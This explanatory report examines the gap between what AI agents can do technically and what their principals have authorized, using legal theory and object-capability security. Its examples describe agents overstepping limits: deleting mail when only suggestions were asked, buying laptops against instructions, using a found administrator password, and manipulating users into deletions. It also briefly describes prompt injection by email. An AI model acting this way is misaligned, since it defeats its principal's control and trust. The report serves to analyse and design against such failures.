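# Capability and authorization in AI agents: the difference between what an agent can do and what it may do

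## What an agent can do and what it may do

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses tools to act for a person or an organization, for example by sending mail, editing files, booking travel or running code. What an agent can do depends on its skill and on the tools and passwords someone has given it, while what it may do depends on what someone entitled to decide has allowed. This difference, as it applies to employees and computer users, is a long-standing subject in computer security, computer crime law and agency law (the law on people who act for others). It has become important again with AI agents because a user typically connects an account once and then instructs the agent in everyday language.

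Suppose an assistant holds a token for its user's work mailbox. The token is a string of characters that the mail service issues and the assistant presents in place of the user's password. It lets the assistant read, archive, delete and send messages. In one case, the user asks which messages she could delete, and the assistant lists some and also deletes them. In another, she tells it to delete the messages she no longer needs, and it deletes the same ones.

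Instruction A adapts the opening example of *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A user named Emily asks her agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and along the way the agent archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. The threads are low priority and the messages are promotions, so she loses nothing important. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a transgression because it weakens her control over the agent and her trust in it, whether or not harm follows.

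Everything technical is the same under A and B, including the model, the token, the delete command and the messages deleted. Only the user's instruction differs, and it determines whether the assistant did its job or overstepped. B is harder to follow because it covers "the messages she no longer needs", and the mail service does not store which messages those are. If the assistant deletes a receipt that she needed for an expense claim, it is debatable whether the assistant exceeded its instructions or carried them out badly.

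### What happens when the assistant deletes a message

The user in this case is the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. The terms "principal" and "agent" come from law. Zhang and colleagues take their definition from the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law: one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Software fits this definition imperfectly because it refers to two persons. Security engineers also use "principal" differently. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which examines how agent systems distribute authority, defines a principal as any entity, human or model-based, that holds authorizations and to which their use can be attributed. The assistant is also a principal by that definition. The legal sense suits the mailbox example better because it separates the person who decides from the program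 that carries out the decision.

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that deletes a given message. A credential, such as the mailbox token, is evidence that some authority vouches for. Deleting a message works roughly as follows. The model writes out a call to the delete tool, and the tool sends a request to the mail service with the token attached. The service checks that the token is genuine and finds the account it belongs to. This is authentication, which establishes who is making the request. The service then checks whether the token carries the right to delete, and allows or refuses the request. This is access control. The service never receives the user's instruction, so it doesn't take it into account.

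*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual kinds of access-control rule, which attach permissions to roles (payroll clerks open salary files), to attributes of the requester, the object and the surroundings (this device, during office hours), or to relationships such as ownership. These rules do not normally depend on what the user has asked the agent to do, so an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. An older idea, task-based access control, comes closer to covering the request because it ties a permission to a piece of work, such as a numbered case in a welfare office. It has found very little use, according to Clarke's *Access Control in the Era of Active Artefacts* (2024), a critique of how the industry defines these terms.

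### Two senses of "authorization"

In ordinary and legal usage, to authorize is to give official permission or formal authority, a meaning Clarke compares with the technical ones. The security glossary of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, defines authorization as a process for approving a system entity's access to a resource. A guide from NIST, the US standards institute, uses "access control" and "authorization" interchangeably for the decision to permit or deny access.

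In the engineers' sense, the assistant was authorized to delete messages from the mailbox under both A and B, because its token allowed deletion. In the ordinary sense, the user authorized the deletions only under B. So under A, an engineer who finds no unauthorized requests in the log and a user who complains that she never authorized the deletions can both be right.

Separate names are therefore useful. A recorded permission is the entry that makes a computer system let an action through. An agent has authorization to do something when someone entitled to allow it has allowed it. The scope of that authorization is the set of actions, objects, purposes and times it covers. A recorded permission may cover more or less than the authorization behind it. *AuthorityLens* lists three settings for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full Access". A programmer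 who picks "Full Access" to avoid repeated confirmation prompts has changed what the software lets through, but she has hardly authorized the agent to delete her other projects.

Clarke has several objections to the usual definitions of authorization. The IETF glossary uses one word for both the process of deciding and the permission that results. Some descriptions place authorization at the start of a user's session, although what she may do was decided earlier and the session only uses the record of that decision. Most writers also assume that whoever runs the system decides, when it might be a regulator or the patient whose health data the system holds.

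Clarke proposes using "authorization" for the earlier decision, "permission" for its result, and "access control" for the later step that applies the recorded result. This distinction helps because it allows for a record that misstates the decision, but it doesn't fully capture the ordinary sense of authorization. Clarke defines the deciding authority as any entity with legal or practical power to determine who gets which permission. An administrator who can edit the permission table has practical power even if no one put her in charge of it. On that reading, the definition doesn't distinguish being able to decide who gets permissions from being entitled to decide.

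One of Clarke's examples shows how little a system's record may reveal. Parents send a young child to a cash machine with a parent's card and PIN. The machine reads a valid card and a correct PIN and pays out, as it would for a thief who had watched the parent type the PIN. He wants designs that offer some basis for distinguishing such delegation from criminal behavior, even when the delegation breaches the card issuer's terms.

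*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses three terms to describe this gap more precisely. A permission is a policy entry for one specific operation. A task grant delegates part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant. Under A, the assistant had permission to delete but no task grant that covered the deletions. If it had stopped after the list and the user had answered "yes, remove those", her answer would have been an approval and the deletions would have been authorized. The paper also warns that a valid permission at one step does not carry over to the next: an agent can have access to a document without authority to transmit it. Similarly, the assistant's authority to read the mailbox does not allow it to forward the contents, even though the token also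 covers sending.

### Four combinations of can and may

An agent's skills, tools and credentials together make up its access. Access and authorization can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can** | Under B, it deletes an expired newsletter with a token that covers deletion. | Under A, it deletes a promotion, although the user asked only for suggestions. |
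| **The agent cannot** | Under B, it tries to delete the newsletter, but an administrator has issued it a read-only token. | It has no token for a colleague's mailbox, and nobody has given it leave to look there. |

When an agent attempts a permitted action that it can't carry out, it usually gets an error message and its user soon hears of it, but when it carries out a forbidden action, it gets a success message. The promotion deleted under A is therefore the harder case to notice, and Zhang and colleagues built their tests around this kind of case. Their test environment deliberately leaves the forbidden action technically possible, on the principle that being able to delete files doesn't mean having permission to delete them. Agents took such an action in 19.2% of runs.

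Suppose the blocked assistant, which has a read-only token, finds the administrator's password in an old message and uses it to delete the newsletter. The user did ask for the deletion, but it would be a stretch to read her request as permission to use the password, which she probably had no right to share.

An agent can also cause effects that its access tokens don't cover. For example, a read-only assistant might get messages deleted by persuading the user that they are worthless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might cause catastrophe, lists both unauthorized operations and influence over people with decision rights as routes to consequential action. It concludes that an assessment must cover both what a system is permitted to do and what it can cause.

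### Where recent papers draw the line

Most recent writers on agents accept some version of the distinction, but they draw it in different places. The plainest version is in *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots and other autonomous systems. It treats capability as a property of the system, and permission as a relation between the system and its setting, meaning the regulations, the people it serves, and the oversight in place. Being able to give out medication does not authorize a machine to do so in a clinic. *ARC* adds that capability stays constant while authorization changes with context. That holds well enough for a robot moved from a warehouse to a care home, but less well for software, where one extra access token changes what the same model can do within seconds.

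Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, divide what a system "can" do into capabilities and affordances, and treat permissions separately. Capabilities are what a system can do under ideal conditions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that its surroundings offer it, such as internet access or an email account. Permissions are authorizations to use the capabilities through the affordances. In their example, a system may have access to a social media site but lack permission to post, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site.

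However, their "permission" is closer to a recorded permission than to authorization in the ordinary sense. Stix and colleagues describe it as whether the developers have enabled the system to use what it has. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026), which later applied the framework, separately lists what a system "has access to" and what it "is allowed to" do. It then argues that removing two permissions from the lists would prevent the system from overclassifying information and from potentially leaking it. Withdrawing authorization in the ordinary sense doesn't prevent an action unless somebody also blocks the action. Enabled permissions may be the right thing to track for limiting damage, but they don't explain instruction A, because the assistant had the skill, the affordance and the enabled permission to delete, and still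 overstepped.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates technical capability, assigned role and operational authority. Capability is whatever the agent can produce with its model, tools and credentials. The role is the job its instructions describe. Authority is what the principal has declared the agent may do, narrowed by current policy and evidence. A model told to act as a research analyst may be able to build a valid order for a stockbroker but have no authority to place it. Assigning the role in a prompt steers the model's behavior but does not create an enforceable boundary.

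Shajari also gives the blocked agent a formal place. Write $q$ for a requested action and $x_t$ for the technical conditions at time $t$. The requests that can proceed to the final check are then

$$\{\, q \mid \text{Authorize}(q,t)=\text{Permit} \ \text{ and } \ \text{Feasible}(q,x_t) \,\}.$$

An action must be both permitted and feasible, and neither condition implies the other. A trading agent might have standing authority for orders of up to $10,000, but an $8,000 order can still be put on "hold" because it lacks a compliance clearance that policy requires. If the clearance arrives but the account has too little money, the order is permitted but infeasible. Shajari tested parts of the scheme on one trading prototype with a simulated broker, so for now it is a careful statement of the problem, with little evidence about other domains. The scheme also needs the principal's limits in a form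 that software can apply. For example, a person or program would have to turn "which messages could I delete?" into a rule that excludes deletion.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), by contrast, counts authority among an agent's "faculties", the means by which it carries out its mission, alongside its competencies. One example it gives is a police officer's authority to make arrests. This is partly right, because some acts require a legal power that is distinct from both skill and permission. It is less helpful for explaining the mailbox case, where the assistant lacked authority under A and the deletions still went through.

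### Four views of how access and authorization relate

These choices of wording reflect a disagreement about where an agent's authorization ends and what should keep the agent within it. Four views recur, and the mailbox example shows how they differ.

- Access should match authorization, so that an assistant whose user wants only suggestions holds a token that can read and do nothing else.
- Each action should pass a check against the task, so that the token may stay broad while something compares every deletion with what the user asked for.
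- The technical gate is the limit, so that an assistant with a token that covers deletion stays within its authorization under A as well as under B.
- The principal's expressed wishes are the limit, so that the assistant exceeded its authorization under A whatever its token let through.

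## Ability, permission and legal power as three separate things

The mailbox example was about whether the assistant could delete a message and whether the user had allowed it. If the assistant orders a laptop through the user's account, there is also the question of whether she now owes the seller money, and neither the token nor her instruction settles that by itself. Lawyers use a third concept here, legal power, which is the ability to change people's rights and duties by an act. Much of the vocabulary for it comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal scholar of the early twentieth century.

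### Claims, privileges, powers and immunities

Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different legal relations and reasoned badly as a result. He arranged these relations in pairs and explained them through cases, because he thought formal definitions would be of little use. Each relation holds between two people. Its correlative is the other person's position, and its opposite is the position of someone who lacks it.

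| X has | Correlative: Y has | Opposite: without it, X has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim (a right in the strict sense) | Duty | No-right | X owns land, and Y must stay off it. |
| Privilege | No-right | Duty | X may walk onto her land, and Y has no claim that she stay away. |
| Power | Liability | Disability | Y has offered to sell X a field, and X can create a contract by accepting. |
| Immunity | Disability | Liability | Y has no way to transfer X's land to anyone. |

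A privilege to do something is only the absence of a duty not to do it. It doesn't oblige others to help or to stay out of the way. In one of Hohfeld's cases, the owners of a shrimp salad tell X to eat it if he can, but don't agree not to interfere. X violates nobody's rights by eating the salad, and an owner violates no right of X's by holding the dish so tightly that X gets nothing. The assistant with the read-only token was in a similar position. Its user had allowed the deletion, but that didn't oblige the administrator to issue a token that permitted it.

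Hohfeld uses "license" for the facts that create a privilege, such as an owner's consent. This is close to what this report means by authorization. However, a privilege can also exist without anyone granting it. For example, a landowner doesn't need anyone's permission to enter her own land.

A person has a legal power when they control facts that can change legal relations. If A writes to B offering to sell a piece of land for $10,000, B can put both of them under a contract by posting an acceptance. If the land is worth $15,000, Hohfeld values B's power at about $5,000, although neither party owes the other anything yet. A has a liability, which in Hohfeld's vocabulary means exposure to a change in legal relations, not a duty. Similarly, a citizen who is liable for jury service has no duty to serve until the court and the parties take the steps that create one.

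A privilege concerns whether an act wrongs somebody, while a power concerns how the act changes people's rights. A person can have either without the other. Hohfeld's example is a landowner, X, who has contracted with Y not to sell to Z. X still has the legal power to transfer the land to Z, and presumably the physical power to do what a transfer takes, such as signing a deed. But as far as Y is concerned, he lacks the privilege of making the transfer.

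Hohfeld applied the same analysis to human agents. Someone who appoints an agent (the principal) grants that agent legal powers, such as the power to sell the principal's property or collect a debt, and takes on the matching liabilities. Hohfeld found the word "authority" ambiguous because lawyers used it both for the dealings between principal and agent and for the powers and privileges that resulted. Clarke made much the same complaint about "authorization" in computer security a century later.

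### Acts that count as other acts

Powers of this kind also exist outside the law. In 1996, the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published a formal account of what they called institutionalized power, in which the institution may be a legal system, a company or an informal group. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, illustrate the account with a chairperson who closes a meeting by banging a wooden mallet on the table. Banging the mallet and closing the meeting are separate acts, since a guest who bangs it in exactly the same way does not close the meeting.

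Jones and Sergot's explanation is that the rules of an institution make one act, or one state of affairs, count as another. They write this as a conditional:

$$A \Rightarrow_s B$$

The formula means that in institution $s$, $A$ counts as $B$. For the meeting, the rule is "in this committee, a bang of the mallet by the chairperson counts as the closing of the meeting". Once she bangs the mallet, the meeting is closed as far as the committee is concerned. The rule doesn't determine whether she can reach the mallet, or whether she may close the meeting now, since she could have promised to let everyone speak first.

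The subscript matters because the same act can have an effect in one institution and none in another. *Power and Permission in Security Systems* (Firozabadi and Sergot, 2000) brought the idea to a conference on security protocols. Its first example is a priest who makes a couple married according to the church by declaring them married. Whether the civil registry also treats them as married depends on a different conditional. The other examples are a department head who assigns a subordinate to a project, and an owner who transfers ownership of an item rather than just physical possession. Similarly, in computing, copying a file into someone else's account gives them the data but doesn't determine who owns it.

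Artikis and colleagues distinguish physical capability, institutional power and permission when they specify how software agents from different developers may interact. In their auction, an agent can signal a bid without changing the current price. They call the bid valid only if the agent had the power to make it at that moment. They find no fixed relation between power and permission. Under some rules an agent may do whatever it has the power to do, while under others the designers forbid an act but the agent still has the power to perform it.

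The view that an agent may do whatever its technical controls allow resembles the first of these arrangements, except that it ties permission to ability. A company could adopt such a rule for its own systems, but it would still be a rule, and someone entitled to adopt it would have to do so.

Programming languages for legal rules now make the same separation. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes a language that the three designed to support institutional power as well as permission, prohibition and obligation. The paper notes that someone can lack permission to do something and still have the power to do it.

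Access control researchers have separated the three less carefully. *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* (Jones, Artikis and Pitt, 2012) examines a NIST model that became the basis of the American standard for role-based access control. The model first presents a role as a way of assigning permissions, and soon afterwards as something that could represent tasks, responsibilities and qualifications. A system built on the first description will record that a payroll clerk may open salary files, but has no obvious place to record whether her signature commits the company to a pay rise.

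### The eight combinations

Three yes-or-no questions give eight cases. In the table, "able" means the agent can perform the outward act, such as sending an order or pressing a button. "Permitted" means authorized in the ordinary sense, so "no" includes acts that nobody has addressed as well as acts that are prohibited. "Empowered" means the act, if performed, would have its intended effect on rights and duties.

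| Able | Permitted | Empowered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A purchasing agent orders the paper its manager asked for, and the company owes the supplier. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A support agent approves a refund as its supervisor asked, but company rules give effect only to approvals from the finance team. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A purchasing agent with instructions not to buy places an order with a valid token, and the company owes the supplier. |
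| Yes | No | No | A scheduling agent emails an employee that she has lost her job. Nobody asked it to, and she keeps the job because only the director has the power to dismiss staff. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The board has told a director to sign a lease, and her signature would commit the company, but she has lost her signing key. |
| No | Yes | No | A supervisor tells a new support agent to approve refunds, but nobody has connected the refund tool or changed the rule that reserves approval to finance. |
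| No | No | Yes | The board tells a sales manager to sign nothing more, and the IT department locks her account, but nobody withdraws her power to sign for the company. |
| No | No | No | The mailbox assistant has no access to the company's leases, no leave to deal with them and no power to sign one. |

Hohfeld defines a power as control over the facts that change a legal relation, which seems to imply that the director and the sales manager have no power, since they can't produce those facts. Yet his landowner example treats legal power and physical power as separate. Jones and Sergot's conditional avoids the problem, because "her signature counts as the company's" can be true of someone who has no way to sign. The conditional is also the more practical way to describe the sales manager, because her signature could bind the company if she finds a pen and a paper copy of the contract.

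### A forbidden purchase that binds

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to compare laptop prices and tells it not to buy anything. The agent holds a valid token for the company's account with a supplier, and it orders ten laptops. The supplier's server checks the token and accepts the order. Under the terms of the account, any order placed with the token counts as the company's own.

The agent disobeyed, and the company owes the supplier for ten laptops. The manager's instruction may give the company a complaint against whoever is responsible for the agent, but it is no defense against the supplier, who never heard it. Without such a term in the contract, whether the company owes the money could depend on apparent authority, a doctrine that can bind a principal because an outsider reasonably relied on what the principal conveyed to them.

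This makes the purchase worse than the assistant's deletion of the promotion under instruction A, which was a matter between the user and her assistant. The purchase gives a third party, the supplier, a claim that the company can't extinguish just by saying that the agent overstepped. To cancel the order, the company needs either a power to cancel under the contract or the supplier's consent.

The company could have removed the agent's ability to order by giving it a token that only shows prices. It could also have removed the agent's power to bind the company by itself, by agreeing with the supplier that an order has no effect until the manager countersigns it. Instead it relied on the instruction, the only one of the three options that depends on the agent's compliance. Artikis and colleagues describe the first two options for an automated auction, where the designers can either block a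 forbidden bid in transmission or change the definition of a valid bid so that the forbidden one has no effect.

### A permitted approval that does nothing

In the refund case, the agent behaves properly. A supervisor tells it to approve refunds for damaged goods. It checks a customer's photographs, presses "approve", sees a confirmation, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. But under the company's rules, only the finance team's approval releases a payment, and nobody in finance has seen the request. In the terms used by Artikis and colleagues, the agent made an invalid approval.

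Logging this as an out-of-authorization action would be wrong, because the agent stayed within what its supervisor had asked for. The fault lies with the supervisor, who assigned the task without the legal power it needed, or perhaps with whoever designed an "approve" button that only records a recommendation. The problem may also go unnoticed for a while, and the first sign of it is likely to be an angry customer.

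Whether the approval has any effect depends on which institution's rules apply. It has none inside the company's payment process. But the agent also emailed the customer, and that email might count as a promise by the company under contract or consumer law. An engineer who tests only whether money moved would miss this.

### When ability and power drift apart

Both examples hold the agent's powers fixed, but in practice powers and abilities change over time, often separately. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model for detecting this in systems of AI agents and other actors. Its running example is a broker who holds goods that an owner has asked him to sell. If the broker becomes insolvent, his power to sell lapses and a creditor may seize the goods.

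One part of the model describes the process: which actions are possible at each moment, and for whom. Call its current state $M$. The other part is a list, $I$, of the powers and duties in force. In simplified form, the first test they apply is

$$\text{can}_M(a,t) \Rightarrow \text{pow}(a,t) \in I,$$

or in words: if agent $a$ can now do $t$, then $a$ has a power to do $t$. The second test runs the other way and requires that, for each power or duty on the list, its holder still has some way to exercise or fulfill it, now or later.

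The broker fails the first test if he becomes insolvent before selling, because he loses the power to sell but still has the goods in his shop and can hand them to a buyer. He fails the second test after an ordinary sale, because his power to sell remains on the list although there is nothing left to sell. If the creditor seizes the goods after the owner tells the broker to sell them, the broker has a duty he can't perform. These mismatches can arise without anyone misbehaving, depending on the order in which the owner, the broker and the creditor act.

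Marino and colleagues also prove that editing the list of powers and duties never changes what anyone can do. No rule in the list blocks an action, so every sequence of actions that was possible before the edit is still possible after it. Removing an excess ability therefore requires changing the process itself, for example by taking the goods back, while a leftover power can be deleted from the list. Giving the broker a new power to sell would also make him pass the first test, but Marino and colleagues exclude that kind of repair unless there is an independent reason for it, since it may authorize what was really a design defect.

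The model doesn't determine whether an act without power takes effect, so it can't be used to decide whether someone who buys from the insolvent broker gets good title. Its first test also compares ability with power rather than permission. The agent that bought ten laptops would pass, because it could place the order and had the power to bind the company. To show what the agent did wrong, the model would need a separate entry for the manager's instruction.

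### Is power only another kind of ability?

One might object that legal power, the third column of the table, is just a kind of ability and doesn't need its own concept. The chairperson is able to close the meeting, and the guest isn't. Hohfeld himself thought "legal ability" was the nearest synonym for legal power.

The objection is fair as a point about words, but "able" then covers two facts that can vary separately. Jones and colleagues criticize an earlier computational model on roughly these grounds. In that model, anyone in the role of professor "is able to exercise" the power to oblige a student to write a conference paper, but its designers never explain what that phrase means. It might mean that the university's rules give effect to the professor's order, or that the professor has some way of issuing it. A professor with no access to email could be able only in the first sense.

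Roversi (2022), in *Facets of Power*, sets out the usual distinction in legal and social theory between causal power, which produces factual effects through causal mechanisms, and normative power, which produces normative effects on the basis of rules. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, similarly distinguish what an action causes from what it counts as. A chairperson and a guest can both make a noise by banging a mallet, but only the chairperson's bang counts as closing the meeting. If the committee changes its rules so that only a vote ends a meeting, the chairperson's bang will no longer close it, even though her physical abilities are the same. "Ability" could be defined to include holding the right office under the right rules, but that definition would still have to distinguish physical ability from the power the rules confer.

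Defining legal power as the ability to bring about legal changes is also too broad. Hohfeld notes that someone who assaults another person gives the victim a privilege of self-defense. The attacker controls the facts that change the legal relation, so the broad definition oddly implies that he has a power to confer that privilege. An agent that wipes a supplier's database may likewise leave its company owing damages, but few people would say that it had the power to commit the company to pay them. That debt is a legal consequence of harm, whereas the laptop order counts under the rules as the company's own act of buying. Later accounts of normative power, such as Joseph Raz's, are narrower partly for this reason.

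Roversi nonetheless warns against separating the two kinds of power too rigidly, because they are often connected in real institutions. A power to approve refunds has little effect if the payments staff ignore approvals. Influence can also substitute for a missing power. For example, an agent without the power to sign contracts might give a busy manager who has that power a single draft marked urgent.

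In software, ability and legal power can be closely linked. If a loyalty scheme's terms say that the shop owes whatever balance is in its database, an agent that can change the balance can also change the debt. The agent has that power only because of the terms. If the shop adds a clause that voids entries made in error, the agent can still change the balance, but an erroneous entry no longer changes what the shop owes.

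## Object capabilities and the view that access can be made to match authorization

The purchasing agent's token and the mailbox assistant's token both allowed more than the instructions called for. People who think access should match authorization see this as a design defect, because whoever set up each agent gave it a right it was never meant to use.

The most developed form of this view comes from research on object capabilities. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. "Capability" in this sense does not refer to a model's skills. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, and the best-known argument for it uses a story about a compiler.

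### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a license to write any file in SYSX, its home directory.

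The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to write to that file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program led to use its own rights for a party that lacks them. The compiler had rights from two sources: the user who ran it and its own license. If $R_{\text{user}}$ and $R_{\text{compiler}}$ are the sets of files that each has the right to write, the operating system in effect allowed a write to file $f$ whenever

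$$f \in R_{\text{user}} \cup R_{\text{compiler}}.$$

The billing file was in the second set. The compiler was supposed to use its license only for statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which of its rights it was using. Rights that a program exercises because of the user account it runs under, without specifying which right it is using, are called ambient authority.

The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler can't block all output to other people's directories, because users have good reasons to send it there. It can't block all output to SYSX either, because somebody with legitimate access might want output there. A list of sensitive files would need an update whenever anyone added one. Replacing the union in the formula with an intersection would stop the compiler from recording statistics when ordinary users run it, because they have no right to write to the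 statistics file.

An access list, which records who may write each file, would have protected the billing records but not the statistics file. It is more precise than a license for a whole directory, so the administrator could let the compiler write the statistics file but not the billing file. But a user could still name the statistics file as the place for debugging output, and the list would allow the write because the compiler has to be able to write that file. The list only records whether the compiler may write the file, so it can't distinguish a write the compiler makes for itself from one it makes for a user. Hardy leaves the proof that access lists fail as an exercise, with a reminder that the statistics file needs protection too.

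Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. This would have blocked the overwrite, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and file access was not the only kind of authority.

With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file from the start, and the user gives it a reference, instead of a name, for the debugging output. Each write uses one of these references, which both identifies the file and authorizes the compiler to write to it. A user who can't write the billing file has no reference to it, so they can't pass one on. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, give a Unix version. A launcher with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file. A process can't gain access to another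 file by guessing numbers.

Hardy also reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists. He was a senior architect at Key Logic, which made a capability system, so this claim needs more support than he gives it. His argument about the compiler's two sources of rights doesn't depend on the claim about size.

The mailbox token works much like the compiler's license. A delete request names a message, and the token separately supplies the right to delete it. Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing the assistant to delete a thread from the company's lawyer, an attack known as prompt injection. The stranger has no right to delete that thread, but the assistant does. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) found that three common toolkits for building agents limit which tools a model can call, but by default don't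 check whether the values in a call, such as the account to pay, are authorized.

Hardy's solution only partly carries over to agents. The compiler's code determined which reference received the debugging output, and nothing a user typed could change that. A language model chooses among its references after reading text from many different people. If the assistant holds a reference that can delete the lawyer's thread, the stranger's email might still persuade it to use that reference. Capabilities therefore protect an agent's user mainly by withholding references the agent doesn't need.

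### Four ways to acquire a reference

In the object-capability model, a program consists of objects that hold references to one another. An object can act on another only by sending a message along a reference that it holds, and it can acquire a reference in only four ways. A mail program can illustrate them:

- **Initial conditions.** Some references exist when the system starts. The mail program begins with a reference to the mailbox.
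- **Parenthood.** An object that creates another object gets the first reference to it. The mail program creates an empty list for suggestions and is, for the moment, the only holder of a reference to it.
- **Endowment.** The creator can give a new object some of its own references. The mail program creates the assistant with a reference to the list and another for reading messages.
- **Introduction.** An object with references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other. If the user later asks for a deletion, the mail program can send the assistant a reference that deletes that message.

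In an object-capability system, there is no general way to look up a resource by name, so an engineer can work out which references the assistant could ever obtain by tracing how objects are connected. If the assistant starts with a reading reference and a list, and nothing it can reach will pass it a deletion reference, it will never hold one, whatever text its model produces. Much of the appeal for AI agents is that the engineer doesn't need to predict how the model will behave.

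Most real systems break these rules somewhere. The usual mailbox token is a string, so any program that sees it can copy and use it. Some programming languages also let code inspect and reach objects that nobody passed to it. The blocked assistant found an administrator's password in an old message. In a strict object-capability system, that password would be useless unless the assistant also held a reference to something that accepts passwords, such as a login page. An agent with an unrestricted web browser has such a reference.

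### Facets, forwarders and file choosers

Programmers narrow a reference by putting a facet in front of the resource. A facet is an object that offers only some of the operations of the object behind it. For instructions like A, the mail program could create a facet with a "read" operation, which it passes on to the mailbox, and a "propose" operation, which adds a message to a list that the user sees. The assistant holds the facet and can reach the mailbox only through it. Passing on a right in a narrower form is called attenuation.

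A revocable forwarder passes on every request until its creator switches it off. The creator gives away the forwarder but keeps the switch, and so can end access without the holder's cooperation. Switching it off doesn't undo what has already happened, so an assistant that has read a message still has its contents.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, applies the same idea to coding agents, which often keep access to a file long after they need it. His system, Portico, works from a written contract for each task. In one example, an agent carries a timeout setting over from one source file to another. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test, then asks for the second file. The contract allows this, so Portico gives the agent temporary references for reading and editing the second file. Portico withdraws those references once the tests pass.

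To test this, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks. Portico then rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old reference, while the other version allowed all ten. That difference follows from the design of the comparison, so the experiment does not show how often agents misuse old access. The sample is small, but the results suggest that withdrawing access at the right moment need not prevent an agent from completing its tasks.

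Even with facets and forwarders, someone must decide which references an agent should get. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, argues that people often already make this decision as they work. For example, a person opens a document by clicking on it in a file chooser. In ordinary systems, the application receives the file's name and opens the file using a general right to all of the person's files. Yee proposes that the application start without that right and that the operating system provide the chooser, which returns a reference to the selected file. The person clicks as before, and the click now also grants the application access to that file.

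Yee calls this security by designation and contrasts it with security by admonition, in which a program requests access and the person must respond to a warning. With designation, the person starts the process and knows why the program needs the file. Warnings interrupt people, who learn to dismiss them. He extends the idea to email with a "mail handle", a reference that lets a program send mail to one address. The person grants it by picking a name from the address book.

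He also acknowledges that nobody would select every file by hand for search tools and disk utilities, which need access to the whole disk. He suggests that users grant this access by installing such programs in a special folder. He accepts that warnings are still necessary where the available controls are too coarse to separate what users want from what they don't.

### Permission and authority in Miller's sense

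A program given a narrow reference may still be able to cause broad effects. In *Robust Composition*, a dissertation on making separately written programs cooperate safely, Miller (2006) distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is direct access to an object, while authority covers all the effects a program can cause, including those it causes through other objects. Both terms describe what a program can do, so a program can have authority in Miller's sense to do something that nobody has allowed.

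Suppose the assistant has the facet with "read" and "propose", and a separate clean-up program deletes any message that has been on the list for a week without an objection. The assistant has no permission to delete, but it can get any message deleted by proposing it when the user will be on holiday for the following week. It therefore has the authority to delete, which an audit of its references alone would miss.

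Miller's dissertation defined permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions and several kinds of bound on each. A topological bound considers only which objects are connected, so it would count the assistant as able to cause deletions even if the clean-up program deleted nothing without the user's signature. A behavioral bound also considers what the clean-up program does with a proposal. It is more accurate, but engineers can compute it only if they know how the objects in between behave.

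The distinction sets a higher standard for anyone who wants access to match authorization, because authority in Miller's sense has to match. That is often achievable when all the intermediaries are programs, whose code can be analyzed. The same analysis isn't possible when one of them is a person, such as a user whom a read-only assistant persuades to delete something.

### Counting rights in the mailbox

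Suppose the mailbox contains 1,000 messages, and count one right for each operation on each message. The original token covers reading, archiving and deleting, which makes 3,000 rights. Count sending as one more, for a total of 3,001. Let $H$ be the set of rights the assistant holds and $S$ the set that the user's instruction authorizes. There are two ways for them to differ:

$$\text{excess} = |H \setminus S|, \qquad \text{shortfall} = |S \setminus H|.$$

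The excess is the number of rights the assistant holds without authorization, and the shortfall is the number it is authorized to use but doesn't hold. Access matches authorization when both are zero.

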